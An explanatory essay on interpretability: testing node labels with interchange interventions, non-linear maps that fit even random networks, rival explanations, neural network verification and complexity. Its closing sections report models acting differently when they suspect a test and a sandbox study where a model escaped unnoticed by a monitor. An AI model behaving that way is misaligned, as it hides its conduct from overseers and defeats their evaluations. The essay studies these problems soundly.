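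Lindsey's reasons for the change concern present-day safety work. Developers have relied on reading what models write, including their step-by-step reasoning, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigations of such incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

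## Testing whether a label is right

A label can predict a node's values perfectly even if the rest of the network never uses the node. Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c. One of its nodes holds a+b on every input, but the weight from that node to the output is zero, and a+b reaches the output by another route. The correlation between the node and a+b is 1, so the label "a+b" would get a perfect score from the routine that Bills and colleagues automated. But setting the node to a million wouldn't change the output, so the label is wrong as an account of how the network computes the sum, even though it describes the node's values correctly.

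*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* gives an example of this kind for a probe, a small model trained to read a concept off a network's activations. In a simple addition network, the probe finds seemingly crucial information in activations that have no effect on the output. Probes can even succeed on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple probe used the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews to predict whether the review was positive, and still had some success. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found regions in a dead salmon that seemed to respond to photographs of people.

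*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. Correlation is evidence only for the first condition. Testing whether the system uses the information requires changing the part and observing the effect on the output.

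### Copying a value from one run into another

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network. A researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from others, and proposes a map between those variables and parts of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing the parts always has the effect that the algorithm predicts for the matching variables:

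τ(network after intervention i) = algorithm after intervention ω(i)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates a change to the network into a change to the algorithm.

The usual test is the interchange intervention, which copies a value from one run of the network into another. For the adding task, the proposed algorithm might compute S = a + b and then output S + c, with S matched to a particular node. The researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the node's value. They then run it on a base input, (1, 2, 3), replace the node's value with the recorded one, and let the run finish. In the algorithm, S is now 4 + 5 = 9 and c is still 3, so the output should be 12 instead of the usual 6. If the network still outputs 6, the node has no influence on this answer, however strongly it correlates with a + b.

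An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Each number in the source is 3 more than its counterpart in the base, so swapping in any two of the three raises the total by 6. A node that held b+c would also give 12. A less regular source, such as (4, 0, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the node contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 0, 9) |
| --- | --- | --- |
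| a+b | 12 | 7 |
| a+c | 12 | 15 |
| b+c | 12 | 10 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| the whole sum | 15 | 13 |
| nothing | 6 | 6 |

Researchers test many pairs of inputs, and preferably more than one algorithm that the model might be using. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compared rival hypotheses about the intermediate sum in a GPT-2 small language model trained to add three numbers.

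The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (input pairs on which the altered network gives the output the algorithm predicts) ÷ (all input pairs tested)

If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, so researchers usually test a sample of the pairs. The order matters because copying from (4, 5, 6) into (1, 2, 3) is a different experiment from copying the other way.

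IIA can reveal differences between networks that give the same outputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network with two true-or-false inputs that answers correctly in all four cases. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 possible interchanges. The network departs from the algorithm on six of them, which gives it an IIA of 81.25%. A training update aimed at the interchanges raised its IIA to 100% without changing its four answers.

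### Variables that no single neuron holds

The map can match one variable to several neurons. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a hand-built network that detects whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the same. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the inputs match, and exactly one is positive when they don't. The map therefore matches the variable "same" to the pair of neurons, and the variable is true when their activations are equal.

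In trained networks, several variables often share the same neurons. Suppose an adding network stores S and c in two neurons as

n₁ = S + 2c and n₂ = 2S + c

and outputs (n₁ + n₂) ÷ 3, which equals S + c. On the base input (1, 2, 3) both neurons are at 9. On the source input (4, 5, 6) they are at 21 and 24. Copying only n₁ gives an output of 10, and copying only n₂ gives 11, so neither neuron passes as S. But the combination (2n₂ − n₁) ÷ 3 equals S exactly. If the researcher changes that combination to its source value of 9 and keeps c at 3, the neurons become 15 and 21, and the output is 12. S was there all along, in a direction that no neuron lines up with.

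*Distributed alignment search* finds such directions automatically. The method, described in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), rotates the activations, performs the swap, and then undoes the rotation. Training adjusts the rotation, with the network's weights frozen, until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues report that the method succeeded on a task called hierarchical equality, where the input is two pairs of objects and the task is to determine whether both pairs match or both differ. Earlier work had looked for groups of neurons that served as the variables "first pair matches" and "second pair matches" and found none, but rotating the activations revealed both variables.

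Because the search can fail, a success counts as evidence for the label. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used the search to look for the digit that a language model carries when adding four-digit numbers. After training on 1,024 pairs of problems, the best swap produced the exact predicted answer on one of 64 new pairs (1.6%) for one version of the model and eight (12.5%) for another. Scores on the pairs used for tuning were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%. The models may still have a carry variable in a place or form that the search missed, but these results don't yet justify putting the label "carry" on the parts of the activations that the search picked out.

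### When the map does the work

A rotation is a very limited kind of map. Some networks might store their variables in more complicated ways, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation, or even a linear map. Allowing any invertible map would lose no information, but the map itself could then carry out the algorithm.

A network can add three digits, a, b and c, by lookup. Its hidden layer has a distinct activation for each of the 1,000 inputs, and the output layer reads off a stored total. The network never calculates a+b, but someone can build a map that makes it appear to. Because each activation identifies its input, the map can compute a+b and write the result in one slot, S, while the other slots record the whole input. Copying S = 9 from the run on (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) creates a combination that no real input produces, an S of 9 next to a record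 of (1, 2, 3). The builder can therefore make the map translate this combination into any spare activation, including one for which the output layer gives 12. The same method works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA is 100% even though the map, not the network, computes a+b.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is possible for any algorithm and any network under five conditions:

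- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron per layer to spare.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are weak. For example, if rounding is ignored, a transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) with random weights almost surely meets the requirement of distinct activations. So if any map is allowed, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for the task that fits inside the network.

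The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that one can be found in practice, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity on real networks. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations and similar linear maps gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which suggests that the separate "same" variables are no longer easy to manipulate there. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, which removed the apparent evidence about where the network keeps its variables. The most complex map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

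Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. In the task, the model reads a short text in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango and Kristi gives it away. The text stops just before the recipient's name, and the model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models, at 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Yet a non-linear map gave perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The randomly initialised models could not, so the ability must have come from the map.

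The maps failed to fit one algorithm, which copies the first object in the equality task and does everything else in a single step. IIA stayed at around 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small, because the information does seem to be present in the activations. Flexible maps of the size they trained therefore can't fit every algorithm, but this limit on the search gives no principled reason to trust the fits that succeed.

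### Many explanations for one small network

More than one explanation can fit a network even when the map between the explanation's variables and the network's neurons is restricted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) found this by matching variables directly to groups of neurons, without a learned map, in networks small enough for a nearly exhaustive search.

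The main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One way to calculate it is to work out whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then check that the first is true and the second is false. Another is to work out whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, then check whether either is true. Both methods always give the same answers, but the labels for the middle of the network are different.

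The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues tested two of 56 candidate algorithms and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with circuits, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on their own. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Their neurons could be read as logic gates in 45,543 ways consistent with the activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. Most of these explanations are incompatible because they involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

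Larger networks had even more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the count, but the effect levelled off at about four gates. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

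All of these are toy networks, and a model that does thousands of things with the same neurons may have less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink in large models but say someone would have to show why. There is some reason to expect it to persist. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to language models in which disabling one component barely changes the behaviour because others compensate. If two routes can each produce an answer alone, an explanation based on either can pass many tests.

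The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, and few people worry about the difference. Similarly, someone who only wants to control a network can use any explanation that correctly predicts the effects of their interventions. But an auditor who wants to know whether a node means "this is a test" needs more than correct predictions so far, because two explanations that agree on every swap tried may give that node different meanings and then disagree on the next input.

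### The level of description

Having several explanations for one network is sometimes harmless. An adding network might be described as adding three numbers, as first computing a+b, or as working through the digits and carrying. All of these could be true of the same network, since they differ only in how much detail they give. The rival explanations of XOR are more serious because they conflict at the same level of detail.

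Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, include the choice of level of detail in their definition of an interpretation. An interpretation can treat the whole model as a single variable that turns an input into an output, treat every neuron as a variable, or use one of many levels in between. The two extremes are valid but not much use to a reader. Sun and Toneva argue that it is worth accepting multiple valid interpretations, because a notion of algorithm that ignores the level leads to pathological conclusions about which algorithms are equivalent. They also treat a successful alignment as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network implements an algorithm.

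Their own proposal compares models without picking one interpretation. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To estimate this for two models, they create variants of each model by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether the internal activations of one model's variants are more similar to each other than to those of the other model. The score runs from 0, for models that are easy to tell apart, to 1.

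Sun and Toneva tried this on a task with a known answer, deciding whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. The score averaged 0.43 among the sorting solutions and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with Juana and Kristi, it averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This fits earlier findings that the families solve the task differently. The method can therefore suggest that two models work in the same way before anyone has labelled a node in either. It doesn't help choose the labels, and because it compares activations using linear maps, it also depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

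### Tightening the test

The most direct reply to the non-linear result is to restrict the map. If only rotations are allowed, the map can't do the adding for a lookup table, so a poor score is possible again. In Geiger and colleagues' account, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a stated class of maps. But a network may store a variable in a way the class leaves out. Researchers have found this in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, where an activation's direction encodes the symbol and its size encodes the symbol's position. When Geiger and colleagues wrote, nobody had found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, but researchers who search mostly with linear maps would be unlikely to find one.

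Changing a map can break its labels even if no information is lost. Suppose two on-off nodes are labelled "rain" and "sprinkler". Someone could describe the same pair of values just as completely with "exactly one is on" and "sprinkler is on". But no separate part of the new description holds rain, so they couldn't turn rain off by setting one part to a fixed value. They would have to copy the current value of "sprinkler is on" into "exactly one is on". *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) proves that scrambling coordinates within the block that belongs to one concept, or moving the coordinates to new positions, preserves every labelling of this kind, provided the labels move with them. Any other invertible change breaks at least one labelling. Researchers can use this result to determine how far they can alter a good map without spoiling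 it, but not to find a good map in the first place.

Another reply is to allow complex maps but prefer simple ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, a linear map's IIA rose during training roughly as the model's own ability did, while a complex map's was near perfect throughout. Intuitively, the linear map's score reflects something about the model and the complex map's doesn't. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Nobody has a rule for deciding whether a simple map with an IIA of 90% is better than a complex one with 100%. Researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe should be. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so it may have been supplying some of the answer too.

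Simplicity doesn't settle the choice between algorithms either. In the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the simplest or sparsest explanation was not unique, and it would be odd to reject an otherwise good explanation because it used one more neuron than another. But some preference for simple algorithms seems unavoidable if we want to be able to say that a network made a mistake. Suppose a network treats one pair of different shapes as if they matched. An algorithm with a variable called "same, or this one odd pair" describes the network exactly, and by that description the network made no mistake. To say that it misjudged the pair, we have to keep the simpler label "same" and accept an IIA slightly below 100%.

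Testing on new kinds of input is probably the most useful check. Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps had high IIA on held-out examples but low IIA when the test sentences used names that had never appeared in training. The maps had learned how to handle particular names and had found no general variable for their order. Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should generalise. For example, if a child solves the equality task by judging whether each pair matches, the same account should cover arrows as well as faces, once the child can tell up from down. They cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison in an unfamiliar currency.

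Testing a label on new inputs helps only if some inputs remain untested. XOR has only four, apart from added noise, and the rival explanations agree on all of them. For redundant routes through a network, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends more targeted interventions, which could, for instance, disable both routes at once. It also recommends repeating the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. The non-linear maps on Pythia fail this test. They also score perfectly on the random copy, so a perfect score on the trained model is not evidence that the label is right. The comparison takes little effort and would have exposed the problem without a theorem.

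### What the labelling definition has to specify

Requiring labels to pass interchange interventions makes the labelling definition much stricter, but only if the map is restricted. With an unrestricted map, the lookup table has a node for a+b, a random Pythia model has a node for the order of the names, and nearly every network counts as interpretable.

An unrestricted map changes what counts as a node. A node is supposed to be a quantity that the model computes, but in the lookup table the map computes a+b from the model's activations, so the label describes the map. The labelling definition therefore has to say which maps are allowed, and any claim about what a node means has to specify the map used. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, already stated its claims this way, calling an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to a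 particular alignment. A usable claim would be that a certain direction holds a+b under a given rotation of one layer, with an IIA of 95% on numbers not used in the search and 10% on a random copy of the network. Another label might still pass the same test.

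## What counts as reasoning without black-box experiments

Under the reasoning definition, a model is interpretable if people can reason about it without running black-box experiments. Anyone who has the weights can already do this in a trivial sense, by working through the arithmetic on paper until they reach the output. If that counts as reasoning, every network with published weights is interpretable, including those that nobody understands.

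### Tracing a calculation by hand

GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, and producing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight. A person doing one multiplication a second without stopping would need about four years to find the next token for one piece of text, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second. They would have learned little about the model's output on any other text. Lipton's simulatability has the same weakness when someone follows the steps mechanically.

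The difference between reasoning and a slow run is cost. To count as reasoning, an argument should answer a question about the model with less work than it would take to answer the question equally well by running the model:

work of the argument < (runs needed to answer the question) × (work of one run)

Finding what the model outputs for one input takes only one run, so tracing the arithmetic by hand never counts. Finding whether the output ever exceeds 4 may take a run for every possible input, and a page of algebra takes far less work. Questions about averages fall in between, because a few thousand runs answer them quite well. An argument about an average has to do better than those runs, as the mechanistic estimates in recent research try to do.

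The condition on how much work the reasoning takes also helps with the LessWrong thread's example of a giant decision tree. People could trace the tree's decision for one input but couldn't predict its behavior in novel circumstances. Another participant replied that being able to trace a decision is already an improvement over neural networks, and that the same complaint applies to any large piece of software.

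Both sides have a point. Tracing a decision tree on one input also shows what it does with many others. Suppose each input has 100 yes-or-no features and the tree reaches a verdict after checking 20 of them. Every input with the same 20 answers gets the same verdict, so one trace settles 2 to the power 80 cases. Tracing a network's arithmetic gives nothing comparable. But the trace doesn't cover inputs that take another branch. It is even less useful if the tree works through a problem word by word, with each word added to the next input, because someone would have to trace the whole sequence to learn where it ends. The tree is therefore interpretable if the goal is to explain a particular verdict, but hardly at all if the goal is to predict what it will do with a new kind of problem.

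### Working out a range

Take a model with two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1

The output rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so it is highest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it equals 4, and lowest at x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, where it equals −1. This two-line argument covers infinitely many inputs and doesn't require knowing what x₁ and x₂ stand for.

A black-box tester who picks points at random would come within 0.1 of the maximum about once in 1,200 tries. After ten thousand tries, they might well guess that the maximum is 4. But without the formula, they couldn't rule out a narrow spike between the points they had tried.

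A network with two ReLU units is slightly harder:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1

Each unit ranges from 0 to 1, so adding the two ranges puts g between 0 and 2, which is correct but wider than necessary. The first unit is active only when x is positive and the second only when x is negative, so they never contribute together and g actually ranges from 0 to 1. We can therefore rule out g exceeding 1.5 by using the relationship between the units, but not from their separate bounds alone.

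There are two mechanical ways to notice this. One is to split the interval at zero. On the positive half the second unit is off and g runs from 0 to 1, and the negative half is the same with the units exchanged. The other is to replace each unit by a straight line that lies on or above it:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1) ÷ 2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x) ÷ 2

Adding the lines cancels x and leaves g ≤ 1. The interval method fails because it drops the two units' shared dependence on x, which the lines preserve.

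Ignoring such connections makes the bounds much looser in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, split the bounding of a network across two processors, which forced them to use plain intervals in some parts of deeper networks. For a small digit classifier, the result agreed with the usual bounds to seven decimal places. For a version with twice as many layers, the bounds moved by up to 5.6, and for one with three times as many, by up to 792. All these bounds were still correct, but a bound that is hundreds of units too wide rarely proves anything useful.

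A commenter in the thread gave a practical example of the same contrast. They had trained a simple network to approximate a physical system. With a linear model, they wrote, it would have been trivial to guarantee that the output was smooth and always moved in one direction, even where there was no data. The same guarantee took considerable effort with a sufficiently complex network.

### Letting a machine do the reasoning

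Neural network verifiers are programs that automate this kind of argument. The user supplies a network, a region of inputs and a property to prove about the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how a leading verifier works. To show that an output F(x) is positive throughout a box of inputs, it constructs a linear function that lies below F everywhere in the box and finds that function's minimum there. A positive minimum proves the property. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box into smaller ones, where a linear function can fit F more closely, and tries again. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once.

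Verifiers that stop after the bounding step are incomplete because they may return "unknown", though they never certify a false property. Complete verifiers keep splitting until they find a proof or a counterexample, or run out of time. They can run out of time because, if n units could be either on or off, there are up to 2^n combinations to consider.

One run on the right input is enough to refute a claim about all inputs, but proving the claim requires reasoning. *alpha-beta-CROWN* begins by using the network's gradients to search for an input that violates the property. In the experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), that search found every counterexample in all four sets of problems before any splitting began.

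The size of the networks is the main limitation. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, sets standard problems for these tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year, on 25 sets of problems. The list for 2026, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, includes these:

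| Network | Parameters | Question for the verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Do all points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same class? |
| Aircraft collision advisories | 13,000 | Do the turn advisories satisfy ten stated properties? |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the class stay the same if every pixel changes by up to 1/255? |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Does the class survive small changes to the image? |
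| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Does the class survive changes to anything from one pixel to all 150,528 inputs? |

These are the sizes of the networks that the organisers set, and a tool may time out on any of them. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to difficulty, since a change to one input pixel of a huge network may be easier to analyse than a change to every input pixel of a small one. Vorobyov and Ilyushin obtained a complete proof for one property of the larger CIFAR-100 network. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas* reports proofs for some properties of image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters.

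Transformers are especially difficult to verify. Several of the competition's problem sets include vision transformers, and one is devoted to them. The two networks in that set have only two or three layers, because their designers made them shallow and narrow to keep verification manageable. The Qwen model whose neurons Goodfire labelled has about 35 billion parameters, more than 400,000 times as many as either network.

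The sentence classifier deals with language, but the proof covers only the classifier itself. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives 30 of them. One of the classifier's two versions is meant to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. If the language model places an unusual phrasing of that question outside the box, the certificate doesn't apply to it.

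### Must the reasoner be a person?

The forum comment behind the reasoning definition specifies "humans", but a verifier can certify a property by splitting a region of inputs into thousands of small boxes without anybody understanding why the property holds. The user learns that it holds for every input in the region, which is much more than testing could show, but they couldn't explain why or adapt the argument to a slightly different question.

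Excluding such proofs seems too strict. People accept a long multiplication from a calculator, and they would be right to prefer a certified collision advisory to an uncertified one that was easier to read. But counting these proofs as reasoning without qualification would be too loose, because a person who can only submit queries has to think of the right one. Someone who reads the code of a tree detector and sees that it looks for green pixels will realise that it fails in winter. A verifier would find that failure only if someone had specified winter forests as a region of inputs.

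Such a region is difficult to describe. Boxes of pixel values are easy to write down, but no box contains all and only the pictures of bare trees. One set of problems in the competition deals with this by attaching a second network, which draws a picture of a car at a requested distance. The verifier then checks that the distance estimated from the picture matches the request. The proof holds for every picture the second network can draw within the stated limits, but it doesn't show whether those pictures resemble real roads. Verification still needs meaningful inputs and outputs, even when the internal nodes have no labels.

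Users also have to trust the verifier. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong verdict and awards 10 for a right one, and it includes artificial problems with known answers to expose bugs. Many verifiers treat the network's numbers as exact, but computers round them, so even a correct proof can describe a slightly different network from the one that runs. The organisers changed their rules in 2026 partly because one verifier could prove a property while another returned a counterexample that existed only within the allowed rounding error.

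Another set of problems from the competition uses a tool called *Relusplitter*, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify. It replaces units that were always on or always off in the region with units that can switch. No black-box experiment could tell the two networks apart, yet the original is more interpretable under the reasoning definition. So the definition applies to a model as written, not to the function it computes.

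### Which questions have efficient answers

If a machine is allowed to do the reasoning, complexity theory can compare whole families of models. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) does this for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. Under its definition, one family is more interpretable than another for a given question if answering that question is provably in an easier complexity class for the first family.

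They compared three families. The first generalises decision trees by allowing branches to rejoin, the second consists of linear models with a threshold, and the third of ReLU networks. "Easy" below means that some method takes a number of steps that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the model:

| Question | Tree-like diagrams | Linear models | ReLU networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k inputs reverse the verdict? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
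| Do these particular inputs settle the verdict alone? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many cases get a yes? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

No polynomial-time algorithm exists for the NP-complete or coNP-complete questions unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. Theorists believe that problems with the other two labels are even harder.

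A linear example shows why some of these questions are easy. Suppose a model's inputs are each 0 or 1, and it outputs yes when 3a + 2b + c is at least 4. If all three inputs are 1, the total is 6. Setting a to 0 lowers the total to 3 and reverses the output, so one change is enough. The smallest set of inputs that guarantees a yes can be found by fixing inputs at 1, largest weight first, and assuming the rest are 0. Fixing only a guarantees a total of just 3, but fixing a and b guarantees 5, so two inputs are enough. Sorting the weights is enough to answer both questions for any number of inputs.

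Counting the inputs that get a yes is harder. In this example, three of the eight possible inputs do, which we can find by trying all eight. But 50 yes-or-no features give about a quadrillion possible inputs, and no known method efficiently gives the exact count for every choice of weights. In a decision tree, each endpoint covers a known number of inputs, so we can get the count by adding those numbers for the endpoints marked yes.

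These results support the common view that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks, except that counting is as hard for linear models as for networks. They don't rank trees against linear models, because each makes a different question easier to answer. Barceló and colleagues also show that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. They don't claim that their notion is the right definition of interpretability. Their results also describe the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to analyse than the hardest member of its family.

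"Easy" is also relative to the size of the model, and a decision tree can be enormous. A tree that reports whether an odd number of its 30 inputs are 1 has to check all of them on every path, so it needs over a billion endpoints. A ReLU network can do the same with one layer of about 30 units. Converting a network into a tree makes each question easy relative to the number of nodes, but the tree may have too many nodes to be useful.

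Later papers extend the approach to other models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies models that combine the predictions of several simpler ones. The number of simpler models matters. Three decision trees with 100 endpoints each produce at most a million combinations of endpoints, which a computer can check one by one, but a hundred such trees produce up to 10 to the power 200. Using very small trees doesn't help if there are enough of them, because each can encode one clause of a logic puzzle, and the vote can then depend on whether the whole puzzle has a solution. *Hard to Explain* (2024) is about explanations that have to hold only for realistic inputs. This restriction is sensible because many possible combinations of values in a table of medical records could not occur in any patient. But the realistic inputs have to be specified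 somehow, and if another neural network is used for this, the reasoner has to analyse two networks.

Anyone who claims that a model is interpretable in the reasoning sense therefore has to specify the question, the reasoner and how much work the reasoner may do.

### Interventions

The wording of the reasoning definition allows interventions because they are not black-box experiments, but that classification depends on where we say the model begins. Suppose researchers replace the activations at layer 10 and record the output. If we treat everything after layer 10 as a model in its own right, they have chosen its input and recorded only its output, which is a black-box experiment on that part of the network.

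Interventions also share the main weakness of black-box experiments, because each one yields a fact about a single run. A score of 95% on a sample of interchange interventions is the same kind of evidence as 95% on an ordinary test, and it can likewise fail to hold on new inputs, as happened with the flexible maps when Sutter and colleagues introduced new names.

Interventions are justified when they support conclusions about a model's structure. In the network g, switching off the second unit changes the output at x = −0.5 from 0.5 to 0 and leaves the output at x = 0.5 unchanged. A few such runs suggest that at most one unit is active at a time. We can then prove this from the weights for every x, because x and −x are never both positive. It seems best to accept interventions as evidence under the reasoning definition, but to judge a model interpretable only if people can use that evidence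 to reach conclusions beyond the runs they made.

### What tests miss

Reasoning without black-box experiments is needed partly because tests can miss rare failures. When N independent tests produce no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/N. If a fault occurs once in ten million uses, a million tests have a 90% chance of missing it, yet it would occur about a hundred times a day in a service with a billion daily uses.

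That calculation assumes that the tests resemble actual use, which is sometimes impossible to arrange in advance. A commenter in the thread gave the example of networking code that handles an error the operating system cannot yet produce. Programmers cannot yet trigger the error in an ordinary run, but they can read the code and check that it will respond correctly once the error exists.

The resemblance also fails if the model can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, notes that models sometimes act differently when they suspect a test, and that this could hide capabilities or tendencies that would appear in deployment. The UK's AI Security Institute described the problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude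 Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. If it does behave differently, tests could greatly understate how often it misbehaves. For example, a model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehave 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of all test runs. If it never suspects a test in real use, it will misbehave 5% of the time there, which is 25 times the rate seen in testing.

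There is little evidence on how much test awareness changes a model's behaviour. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored whether internal signs of test awareness had shaped a concrete choice. Scores were above the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The 43% figure also depends on the tools reading the model's internals correctly, which is far from certain. Still, outputs alone would not have shown awareness that the model never expressed.

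The institute's other results concern people or programs that watch a model at work. Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. This leaves less evidence for an observer who relies on written reasoning. In a simulated sandbox with weak defences, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, as 凤凰网 reports, while earlier models stayed below 15%. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused the task in 64% of runs, so the undetected escapes amount to about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,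 2026), the technical report behind these figures, concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Reasoning from the weights avoids test recognition, because a proof about a region of inputs doesn't require running the model on a test. Interventions still run the model on inputs that it might recognise as artificial. Researchers can partly remedy this, as black-box testers can't, by looking for an internal sign of test awareness, suppressing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

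### The argument that black-box access is enough

By contrast, *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting a model, and that being able to run the model at will is both necessary and sufficient. For example, doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and people with new pacemakers check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop.

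The formal version starts from a "contract", which specifies the inputs a model will face, the tasks it should perform on them and what counts as success. Trustworthiness is then the probability of success given the evidence about the model's behaviour:

P(the model fulfils the contract | evidence)

Shen treats an AI system as a deterministic function, counting any random numbers among its inputs. Testers with plenty of samples from the inputs in the contract can estimate the system's success directly, without needing interpretability. With 10,000 samples, an estimate of average accuracy is good to within about one percentage point.

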